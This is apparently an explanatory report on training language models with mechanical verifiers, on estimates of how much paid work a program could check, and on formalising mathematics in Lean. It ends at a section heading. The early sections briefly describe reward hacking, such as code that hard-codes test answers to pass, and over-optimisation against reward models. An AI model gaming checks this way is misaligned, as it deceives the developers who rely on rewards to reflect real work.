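# How much valuable work a machine can check, and whether training on checkable work carries over to the rest

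## What does it mean for a machine to check work, and why does it matter for training AI?

Mechanical verification means deciding whether a piece of work is correct by running a fixed procedure, with no person or AI model exercising judgment during the check. The program that does the checking is called a verifier. For example, a test suite checks a program by running it on inputs for which someone has written down the right outputs. Proof assistant software checks each step of a mathematical proof against the rules of logic, and a script can mark an exam from an answer key. Verifiers are decades old, but they have become central to AI since about 2024 because developers use them to train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. The verifier marks the model's attempts, and the training process uses those marks to adjust the model.

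### From a score to a better model

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and works on whole answers. The training program gives the model a question and collects several attempts, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. It scores the attempts, adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with the adjusted model. Nobody has to write a good solution in advance, as long as the model sometimes produces one.

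*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained the model of that name, gives an idea of the scale. For a first version, R1-Zero, each training step took 32 questions and drew 16 attempts at each. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. Within each group of 16, an attempt's pull on the model depends on how far its reward $r_i$ stands above or below the group's average:

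$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a right attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Over this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

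The score can come from two places. One is the reward model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made ChatGPT usable. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train the reward model, a second neural network, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then scores the attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the main textbook on the subject, gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost. There is no correct answer to compare a response with, so one score has to reflect clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness.

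The other source is a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), which released a family of openly available models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In its commonest form, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets it out, the reward for an output $o$ to a question $q$ with reference answer $y$ is

$$R(o, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer extracted from } o \text{ matches } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

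and training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that maximise the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(o,y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of training questions and $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)$ is the model's distribution over outputs for $q$. The goal is for the model to answer as large a share of the questions correctly as it can. This reward is a clean signal, but it may be rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, identifies exploration as the main difficulty of RLVR, since few attempts at hard questions earn any reward. The survey also warns that a verifiable reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality.

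### Over-optimisation

A reward model approximates human judgment, which it learns from a limited set of examples. Reinforcement learning pushes the model being trained towards whatever scores well, including responses unlike any in those examples, where the scores mean little. Past some point, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers have measured how this over-optimisation progresses. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and strings of rare words that happen to score highly. He regards the problem as unavoidable wherever a learned model supplies the reward.

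DeepSeek used no reward model for reasoning tasks because it had observed that reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. For general conversation it had no alternative, so it trained one reward model on 66,000 preference pairs and another on 106,000 safety-labelled prompts. Again for fear of reward hacking, it used these only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, whereas it ran more than 10,000 steps on rule-based rewards. This is one developer's experience, not a controlled comparison.

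A proof checker or a test run does not degrade in this way. It applies the same rules to every submission, so a proof with a gap fails whether a weak or a strong model wrote it. But the specification, the precise statement of what the work must satisfy, can be wrong, and the verifier checks only against that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says RLVR's only failure mode is that the model finds something that passes without being correct. Having only one failure mode is less reassuring than it sounds, because a stronger model is more likely to find a hole in the specification, even though the hole stays the same size.

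### Four grades of check

**Formal proof** is the strictest kind of machine check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small, carefully written core program called the kernel checks every step against the axioms. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the rest of the software can be complex and even faulty, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) used this check as a training reward, which the model earned only when Lean accepted its whole proof.

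The human work is stating the theorem in Lean's language, which is very slow by hand. For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, developers instead had a language model translate about a million problems, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The risk is then that the translation is wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) stresses that the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. This may matter less for training than it seems, because the kernel can still correctly check a proof of a mistranslated problem. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the theorem. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration in Lean, calls a verified proof of a flawed statement mathematically meaningless.

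The kernel can also have bugs, though rarely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of 22 July, reports one that let a malicious program trick the kernel into accepting a proof of "False", from which any theorem follows. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, so AI has already helped to find a flaw in the strongest kind of verifier. That bug did not affect Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, but the one reported six days later in *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) did. An independently written checker did not share the later bug, though Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in the independent checker. Lean's developers have fixed both kernel bugs.

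A machine can also check code by **running it against tests**. Lambert's example is a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, with three tests: the function must give 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. The reward is 1 if the function passes all three. A function that hard-codes those three answers also passes, so somebody has to write enough tests to make cheating harder than writing a correct function. The tests still check only the inputs they contain.

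**Simulation** runs a proposed action in a model of the world and measures the outcome. For example, a simulator can run a driving program through a million junctions and count the collisions. Lambert lists self-driving, chip design and video games among reinforcement learning's successes outside language. Games are easy to simulate because their rules define everything that can happen in them. In other domains, people must first build the simulator, and a good result carries over to reality only as far as the simulator is realistic.

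**Comparison with a stored answer** takes the least computation to run. Asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the model writes its final answer in a marked place, a script extracts it, and the model earns the reward if the answer is 77. Even this check makes mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats verifiers as rejecting some correct answers and accepting some wrong ones, and derives corrections to the training for both errors. The method also requires someone to have solved the problem already.

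Kim's blog essay *Rethinking Verifiability* argues that some tasks come with their own check, such as a program that comes with tests. Without the stored answer to a competition math problem, however, checking a proposed solution is almost as hard as finding one. Much of the work called verifiable therefore has a check during training but not when the model meets a new problem, so the training is valuable only if it carries over.

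### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gave the idea its best-known form. His law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
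2. Fast: checking one solution takes seconds.
3. Scalable: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks real quality closely.
5. Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked by how good they are, beyond pass or fail.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and uses the best to generate new ones. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A program can check any proposed packing immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is better, so the problem meets all five conditions. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. He acknowledges that checking is sometimes slower than doing the work. Fact-checking an essay, for example, can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a bison-and-broccoli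 diet in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he points out that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so existing benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks. The evidence therefore shows that AI can solve many checkable tasks, but not that hard-to-check tasks are harder for it to solve.

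That other half is the bolder part of a similar argument in *Verifiability*, by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In the 1980s, he argues, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could spell out the steps; now it is whether a model can practise the task. For that, the environment must be *resettable* (a new attempt can start afresh), *efficient* (many attempts are possible) and *rewardable* (an automated process scores each attempt). Efficiency covers Wei's speed and scale. Resetting is an important addition, because some work, such as a merger negotiation, cannot be rerun. Karpathy concludes that checkable tasks such as mathematics and code advance fast, possibly past the best human experts, while creative and strategic work, and work that relies on context and common sense, lags behind. Progress there has to come from imitation or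 from generalisation, "fingers crossed". He offers no measurements, though experiments on open-ended work can test the claim. One of his examples of a verifiable target is the time people spend watching videos, which a machine can count exactly but few would call a measure of good work.

### Is checking really easier than doing?

Both arguments rely on the intuition that checking a solution takes less effort than finding one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces one version of this intuition to the famous computer science question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. These problems make up, roughly, the class NP. Most researchers believe that some of them can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

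This argument is close to circular, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program stops.

One answer is that whoever orders the work can refuse what they cannot check. Someone who wants a program that stops, for example, can reject any program that does not obviously stop. The intuition that checking is easier than doing also seems to fit everyday life, since reviewing a paper takes less time than writing it, but nobody expects a reviewer to catch every error. Establishing that a large program has no security holes is far harder than glancing through it. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, but a layperson can see only that the pages load, not whether a thief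 could get at the passwords. A second system that hunts for flaws can make checking manageable, because anyone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. However, finding and fixing ten holes does not establish that there is no eleventh, because a flaw that everyone misses never turns up as a counterexample.

Letting a verifier reject work it cannot confirm settles more in training than it does in the general dispute. Answers that are too hard to check earn no reward, so the puzzle about whether programs stop loses most of its force. The circularity remains, though, because the tasks that are easy to check are largely ones people chose for that reason, and no theorem establishes how much of the economy resembles them.

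Measurements on language models favour the intuition that checking work is easier than doing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own mathematical proofs and compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. Apart from a few problems, each model's rate of correct verdicts was consistently higher than its rate of correct steps. That is a low bar, since a model that approved every step it wrote would score the same on both. These verdicts also came from models, whereas a mechanical verifier needs a specification before it can judge anything. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models' advantage at checking does not extend to writing the check. Verification is easy only once the specification exists, and any gap in the specification carries over to everything it is later used to approve.

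### Share and transfer

How far verifiers can take AI training therefore depends on the share of valuable work that a program can usefully check, and on transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of task that were not in the training data. Lambert reports that gains from RLVR extend to questions, and some whole domains, that the models never saw in training. It is still unclear how many domains benefit and by how much.

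The gain from training only on checkable work depends on both how much work is checkable and how well the training transfers. Let $s$ be the checkable share and $t$ the transfer ratio, which is the gain on a task from training elsewhere divided by the gain from training on the task itself. Training on checkable work alone then delivers roughly $s + (1-s)\,t$ of the gain from training on everything. If a fifth of work is checkable, that is about 20% with no transfer and 60% with a transfer ratio of one half. If four-fifths is checkable, it is about 80% even with no transfer. The formula assumes that all tasks are equally valuable and that transfer is the same for every task, and neither is true. The transfer ratio is also hard to estimate for work without a check, because the gain from training on that work directly is hard to measure. But a developer deciding whether to build more verifiers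 or keep repairing reward models needs some estimate of both the checkable share and the transfer ratio.

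## What share of paid work could a program check?

No statistical agency counts how much work a program could check, so any estimate has to start from a list of what people do at work. The standard list for the United States is the Department of Labor's O*NET database, which describes about 900 occupations in some 18,000 short task statements. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses O*NET to assess how easily a developer could build an environment for training a language model on each task by reinforcement learning. One component of the assessment scores how objectively someone could verify the result of each task, which gives a rough range for the share a program could check. The overall result is not an estimate of that share, because a training environment can take its rewards from a reward model or a model judge as well as from a program.

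Developers already behave as if a lot of office work could become training material. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite press reports that OpenAI expects the entire economy "to become a Reinforcement Learning Machine", with systems training on recordings of professionals at work. They also cite reports that Meta records its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train agents. Startups build imitation workplaces, with email and chat software, where a model can practise a white-collar job. Training in these workplaces also requires a way to judge whether the model did the job well.

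### How the RL Feasibility Index scores a task

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, 17,951 O*NET tasks from 894 occupations. Each task came with the name of its occupation and a long set of scoring instructions. The occupation matters because the same words can describe different work. "Draft written correspondence," for example, is routine for a legal secretary but strategic for a chief executive.

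The model first judges whether a task needs a human body. If it does, the model scores it zero and stops, which happened for 43.9% of the tasks. A zero therefore means that nobody could build the training environment purely in software, not that nobody could check the work. For example, washing dishes scores zero even though a camera could probably detect whether a plate is clean.

Each remaining task gets a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning. The table gives the two ends of each scale and the scores of two invented tasks.

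| Dimension | A score of 1 | A score of 10 | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Only rare experts can judge the work, and they disagree | A program gives a definite verdict | 8 | 2 |
| Simulability | Needs live markets or real people with something at stake | Already digital and very cheap to copy | 8 | 8 |
| Observability | Key information is tacit | All information is available in digital form | 7 | 8 |
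| Variability | Every instance is unique | All instances have the same structure | 5 | 8 |
| Decision depth | Dozens of decisions, each depending on earlier ones | A single step | 6 | 8 |
| Feedback | Rare, late and only about the whole | Immediate, at every step | 8 | 8 |
| Tool access | Complex proprietary screens | Plain text, code or a machine interface | 9 | 8 |
| Tangible output | Quality lies in a process or relationship | A self-contained product | 9 | 8 |
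| **Index** | | | **72.2** | **69.4** |

The index for task $i$ is the average of its eight scores, $\bar{S}_i$, stretched to run from 0 to 100:

$$RL_i = \frac{\bar{S}_i - 1}{9} \times 100$$

Task A's scores average 7.5, so its index is 6.5/9 × 100 = 72.2. Task B's scores average 7.25, so its index is 69.4. A program can check most of task A and hardly any of task B, yet their indexes differ by less than three points. A task with the worst possible verification score and perfect scores on everything else would have an index of 87.5, which is higher than the average for any occupation in the study.

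Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend the equal weights by arguing that a perfectly checkable task with no simulator is no easier to train on than a perfectly simulable task with no check. That seems right, but it supports scoring each task by its lowest-scoring dimension instead of averaging. If lacking either a simulator or a check makes training impractical, a high score on one dimension shouldn't make up for failure on another, as it can in an average. Scored that way, task A would get 44.4 and task B 11.1.

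Tasks as lopsided as B are probably uncommon, because the eight scores tend to rise and fall together. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation among digital tasks, and verification is one of its heaviest components. This makes the index a better guide to checkability than the formula alone suggests. However, the same model gives all eight scores in one reply, so one overall judgement about whether AI can learn a task may affect them all. The study provides no way to tell whether the scores move together because of the tasks themselves or because of how they were scored.

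### Which jobs score high

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by O*NET's ratings of how important each task is to the job. Data entry keyers (76.1), proofreaders (75.5), payroll clerks (75.2) and order clerks (74.3) score highest, and travel agents and tax preparers are also in the top ten. Forty-seven occupations score zero because all their tasks fail the physical gate, including dishwashers, stonemasons and histology technicians, who prepare tissue samples for the microscope. Among broad groups of occupations, computing and mathematics has the highest average (56.1), followed by office and administrative support (53.2), and construction has the lowest (7.6).

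The clerical jobs at the top don't fit well with the claim that checkability opens up new kinds of work to automation. Karpathy lists typing, bookkeeping and calculating by hand as the work that was easiest to automate in the 1980s, and data entry and payroll are similar. Clear rules make it easy to write both a program that does the work and one that checks it. Language models may be able to handle the parts that hand-written programs could not, such as a badly scanned form or a timesheet with a note in the margin, but the study does not test this.

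Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched the index to 94.5 million US positions, which the workforce data company Revelio Labs compiled from public professional profiles. The average score rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of positions to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid. Scores also peak at the middle levels of seniority, averaging 42.9 there, compared with 37.0 for entry-level positions and 34.2 for executives. These differences are small compared with those between occupations, whose scores range from 0 to 76. In a regression that accounts for seniority, pay has no clear relationship with the score, but mid-level positions still score highest.

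None of these figures is a percentage of work, so a score of 42.7 does not mean that a program could check, or a model could learn, 42.7% of the tasks in those jobs.

An earlier version of the paper also compared monthly job openings in 867 occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It reported that openings fell in high-scoring occupations relative to others. The revised version leaves this result out, and it should not count as evidence. Even a solid result would have been hard to attribute to reinforcement learning, because verifiable rewards became central to training only about two years after ChatGPT's release.

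### Exposed to AI does not mean checkable

Most measures of AI's effect on jobs are measures of exposure. The most widely cited comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2024), which rates tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take without loss of quality. A task is *directly exposed* if a chatbot alone could do this, *exposed through software* if the model would need extra tools built around it, and otherwise not exposed. The paper's main score, beta, counts these as 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively.

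Across all 894 occupations, the correlation between exposure and the RL Feasibility Index is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Much of this agreement arises because both give very low scores to manual work. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only tasks that pass the physical gate, the agreement mostly disappeared, and how much remained depended on which version of the exposure measure they used.

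| Exposure measure | Correlation, all tasks | Correlation, digital tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Directly exposed tasks only (GPT-4 labels) | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Beta (GPT-4 labels) | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Both kinds of exposure at full weight (GPT-4 labels) | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Beta (human labels) | 0.85 | −0.10 |

The last row matters most because it is the only one where people, rather than a model, judged exposure. Among digital tasks, occupations that people rated as more exposed were, if anything, slightly less suited to reinforcement learning. An earlier version of the paper, which used an older Gemini model to score feasibility, reported 0.15 rather than 0.38 for the second row. The exact numbers are unstable, but none of them justifies treating an exposure score as a measure of checkability.

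Musicians, chief executives and microbiologists are more exposed than they are trainable. A language model can draft a chief executive's speech in seconds, but there is no objective test of a good speech, and feedback on a corporate strategy may take years. Railroad conductors and nuclear reactor operators are more trainable than exposed, because they do little writing but instruments show the outcome of their work almost at once. These mismatches are a small part of the labour market. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink split occupations at the median of each measure and found that 75% of the positions in Revelio's data for October 2022 were in occupations above both medians. Another 5.4% were in occupations with high exposure and low feasibility, and 3.3% were in occupations with low exposure and high feasibility. The high-exposure, low-feasibility group has an average salary of about $123,000,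 and 44% of its members are managers or above.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, offer a likely reason why direct exposure remains linked to feasibility while the broader measures do not. They classified exposed work as routine or non-routine. Routine cognitive tasks, such as processing standard records, make up about two-thirds of the labour that is directly exposed. Work exposed through software is 70% non-routine, and a third of it is thinking work that also involves dealing with people. So for most of the work economists call exposed, a model might help a great deal but a program would struggle to grade the result.

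### A range for the checkable share

The verification score offers a more direct route. Among the 10,045 digital tasks with complete scores, its median is 5 and its 75th percentile is 7. These tasks are 56% of all the tasks that received a valid score. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink do not turn this into a share of work, but some limits follow by arithmetic:

- At least a quarter and at most half of digital tasks score 7 or more on verification, which is between 14% and 28% of all tasks.
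- At most a quarter of digital tasks score 8 or more, which is no more than 14% of all tasks.

The choice of cut-off is a judgment because the instructions describe only the two ends of the scale. Only a score of 10, a "fully deterministic programmatic check", clearly means that a program can check the task, and the share of tasks that score 10 could be far below 14%. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published their task-level scores, so anyone can replace these limits with an exact count for any cut-off.

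Several features of the scoring make the range too high. The instructions tell the annotating model to allow for rubrics, model judges, and methods that researchers could plausibly develop within five years. They also state that subjective tasks become feasible once someone breaks them into verifiable criteria. A task might therefore score 7 because a language model could grade it against a list of criteria, rather than because a program could check it with a fixed procedure. The annotating model also receives only the occupation's name and a one-line description, and such a short description makes work sound simpler than it is. "Prepare tax returns", for instance, includes arithmetic that a program can check, but also choices about what to claim, on which a tax adviser and an inspector might disagree.

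Other features push the range too low. It leaves out all physical work, some of which sensors could check. It also treats each task as a single unit, so a task that is half checkable may fall below the cut-off and not count at all. Tax preparation, for example, could fall on either side of the cut-off.

The choice of annotating model adds further uncertainty, which the study's robustness test does not remove. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and with GLM-5.3, an openly available Chinese model. Occupation scores from the three models correlate at about 0.97, and any two of them agree on the physical gate for at least 93.6% of tasks. Agreement is much higher than the 57% to 73% that Yin and colleagues found in 2026 when they had three language models apply the exposure rubric of Eloundou and her colleagues. But a correlation compares only rankings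 and relative gaps, so it would stay at 0.97 if one model added ten points to every score. That shift would not affect a ranking of occupations, but it would matter a great deal for a share, which depends on how many tasks pass a fixed line.

The levels differ between models. GLM-5.3 gives digital tasks an average index of 59.6, against 52.0 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 52.1 for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the paper's earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 45.5, and the 75th percentile of its verification scores was 6 instead of 7. At most 15% of all tasks reach 7 on those older scores, compared with at least 14% on the newer ones. Some of the change may come from real progress in grading methods that is reflected in the newer model, but some is surely just more lenient scoring. No human experts have scored the same tasks on the same scale, so we don't know which model is more accurate. Moreira Tomei and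 Klein Teeselink list such a comparison as a next step.

### Counting tasks, hours or pay

All the figures above count task statements. A cashier's main activity, repeated hundreds of times a day, counts as one task, and so does an annual stock report. Estimating economic value requires knowing how many hours go into each task and what those hours cost, and O*NET contains neither.

Bouquet and Sheffi came as close as the data allow. O*NET asks workers whether they perform each task and, if so, how often, on a seven-step scale. Bouquet and Sheffi turned each answer into a number of occurrences per year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 260 for daily tasks and 2,080 for those done hourly or more. If $\mu_{i,k}$ is the expected number of occurrences of task $k$ in occupation $i$, the task's share of the job is

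$$\hat{\pi}_{i,k} = \frac{\mu_{i,k}}{\sum_j \mu_{i,j}}$$

They then divided each occupation's employment and wages among its tasks according to these shares, using the 2024 American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The sample covers the equivalent of about 84 million full-time workers.

Exposed tasks make up 57% of employment and 66% of the wage bill. The difference comes from tasks exposed through software, which account for 42% of employment but about 51% of wages because they are concentrated in better-paid jobs. Directly exposed tasks make up 15% of both.

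Nobody has published the same calculation for checkable work, and the correction could be far larger than nine points. Bouquet and Sheffi found that, out of 8,491 tasks, the top 1% account for 23% of all wages and the top 10% for 66%. If the same concentration holds for O*NET as a whole, a group containing 14% of all tasks could account for more than two-thirds of pay if it contained the biggest tasks, or well under a twentieth if it contained the smallest. We can therefore infer very little about checkable tasks' share of the economy from a limit on their number.

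Weighting by jobs might raise the figure. The RL Feasibility Index averages 29.0 across occupations, but 34.2 even among the lowest-paid tenth of positions in Revelio's data. Many people work in high-scoring office occupations, and many low-scoring manual occupations employ few people. Part of this gap probably comes from the data, since office workers are more likely than bricklayers to have a public professional profile.

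The index's weights do not solve the problem. In the earlier version of their paper, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found that occupation scores with and without O*NET's importance ratings correlate at 0.999, so the weighting barely changes the scores. Bouquet and Sheffi show that importance is also a poor substitute for time spent on a task. They found that jobs concentrated on a few tasks pay more when concentration is measured by task frequency, but less when it is measured by importance ratings.

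Weighting by frequency has its own bias, because it treats every occurrence of a task as equally long. Suppose an accountant spends an hour a day reconciling accounts and four full weeks a year writing a financial plan. Reconciling happens 260 times a year and planning once, so the formula gives planning 0.4% of the two tasks' combined weight, although it takes 160 of the 420 hours, or 38%. If checkable tasks tend to be short and frequent, and tasks that rely heavily on judgment tend to be long and rare, weighting by frequency will overstate the checkable share. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may give too little weight to long, infrequent work. In their test, the original shares explain 86% of the variation when non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, but only 56% when they take five times as long.

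The wage figures have a similar limitation, because Bouquet and Sheffi price every task in a job at the same rate. They value an hour that a surgeon spends on billing codes the same as an hour of surgery. If the checkable parts of highly paid jobs are mostly paperwork, a wage-weighted total will overstate the value of checkable work.

### Other evidence

Many exposure indices exist, but few other published figures bear on the checkable share. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink state that no earlier index captures which tasks developers can turn into training environments. The closest earlier work is *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (2018), in which Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock scored 18,156 O*NET tasks for their suitability for machine learning. They found that most occupations contain some suitable tasks but few consist entirely of them, and that firms would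 usually have to redesign jobs to benefit. Their scores predate language models that can write code or grade an essay, so they are a poor guide to what a verifier could check now. Farboodi and colleagues (2026) developed an economic model in which verifiability and frequent reward signals determine which tasks AI takes over first. The model supports the idea that checkability matters, but it does not measure how much work is checkable.

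Firms that sell training data are optimistic about how much of the economy can become a training environment, and their claims deserve strong skepticism. Mercor (2025), one such firm, predicts an industry of people who design environments for AI and judge its output. Such an industry would be good for Mercor's business, and the company gives no testable estimate of the share of the economy involved. Its argument also depends on people continuing to supply the evaluations, which would hardly be necessary if programs could check most work unaided.

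Benchmarks that sample real paid work offer another clue, because their designers had to decide how to grade whatever the sample contained. One is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI maintain. According to *Remote Labor Index*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it contains 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of roughly 25 hours and $600 each. Scale AI uses reviewers rather than a program to compare the model's work with a professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Experts also do the grading for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of paid tasks.

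Scale AI reports that its reviewers agree 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that human judgment is nearly as dependable as a mechanical check. According to Epoch AI's summary, success rates were in the low single digits, and when almost every project fails, reviewers will agree on most of them whatever their standards. Agreement on the few borderline cases would be more informative. Programs might also be able to check some of these projects, even though the benchmark uses human graders. A benchmark covering 23 fields needs one standard for all of them, and "would the client accept it?" works for an animation as well as for a spreadsheet, even if a script could have checked the spreadsheet.

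## How much of mathematics and software can be checked by proof or by running it?

Almost every proof in mathematics could in principle be checked by a proof assistant, and almost every program can at least be run against tests. Mathematics and software are therefore the best cases for mechanical verification, but even there the checks cover much less than they could. Mathematicians have put only a small part of their subject into machine-checkable form, although the price of adding to it has fallen sharply since 2025. Programmers test their work constantly, but their tests reject some good code and pass much bad code.

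### What a Lean proof settles

Because Lean's kernel checks the proof, a reader only has to judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. This saves a lot of work when the proof is long and the statement is short. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a 249-page document whose proofs its staff had helped to translate into Lean. The software company noze points out in a blog post, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), that a reader checking the translation has twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

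Twelve statements can still take time to check, because each depends on definitions that may differ from what a reader expects. For example, Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero. This convention is harmless inside the library, but if an author forgets to exclude zero, the theorem may mean something they didn't intend.

Someone writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file, and a tool named Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement and adds no axioms of its own. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, records that Anthropic's August 2026 results on the Riemann zeta function pass this check. Comparator cannot check whether the trusted file states the intended theorem.

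Lean also cannot check whether a theorem was worth proving. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses several hundred new results that OpenAI released in October. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knows of no direct practical use for any of them. One is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is central to signal processing, and its advantage is so slight that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He is still enthusiastic about the results because he expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas. But a proof can pass Lean's kernel without anyone understanding it. In training, the reward from Lean is the same for a deep theorem as for a pointless one, so people or another model must choose which theorems are worth attempting.

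### How much mathematics Lean already holds

Nobody has a good measure of how much mathematics has been formalized. Mathlib, the main library, had about two million lines and more than 200,000 theorems by late 2025. Mathematicians publish roughly a hundred thousand papers and books a year, so the formalized share must be very small.

Mathlib grows slowly because experienced volunteers read every contribution. They judge whether a definition is general enough and whether others can build on it, which Lean's kernel does not check. Lean Pool, a separate collection, takes formal proofs that do not fit Mathlib's scope and uses automatic style checks and a language model's judgment instead of human reviewers. Its 129 projects, with 900,009 lines in total, all compile without gaps in the proofs, so the collections differ in how far a mathematician would want to rely on their definitions.

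Coverage is also patchy. Until recently the largest gap was algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, which is central to modern number theory. Anyone who wanted to check a new paper in the field first had to formalise decades of background. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents from the startup Axiom have translated the Stacks Project, the field's standard open reference, into Lean. The translation turned roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of code, several times the size of Mathlib.

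That is about 2,100 lines per page. Some of the length must come from what a research text leaves unsaid, and some is probably verbose machine-written code, which the kernel accepts. If nobody reads the 16 million lines, the project's value to other mathematicians depends on the definitions and the statements of the main theorems.

### What it costs to formalise a page

In the 2000s the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, who compared the proof assistants of the day, estimated that an expert needed about a week to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. At that rate, formalizing the Stacks Project would have taken one person around 150 years, and its pages are much harder than a textbook's.

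Three projects show how far language models have cut this:

- Josef Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, had models formalise much of a 241-page part of a standard topology textbook, in a proof checker other than Lean. Most of the work took two weeks and about $100 in subscription fees.
- Gloeckle and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, put more than 500 pages of graduate-level combinatorics into Lean in a week, using some 30,000 instances of Claude Opus 4.5. They estimate that the computing cost no more than a team of human experts would have.
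- OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, formalising and checking the result took another 17 hours, or about a fifth as long.

The price per page varies between these projects. Urban's comes to less than a dollar, but he paid a flat-rate subscription, which may be far below the cost of the computing. Gloeckle and colleagues' estimate is closer to an expert's salary, though the work took a week and a team would have needed much longer. None of the projects needed the years of scarce expertise that formalisation used to require. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London began in 2024 with five years of funding. According to the Lean FRO's timeline, Anthropic announced its own Lean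 formalisation of the theorem in September 2026.

### The 722 manuscripts

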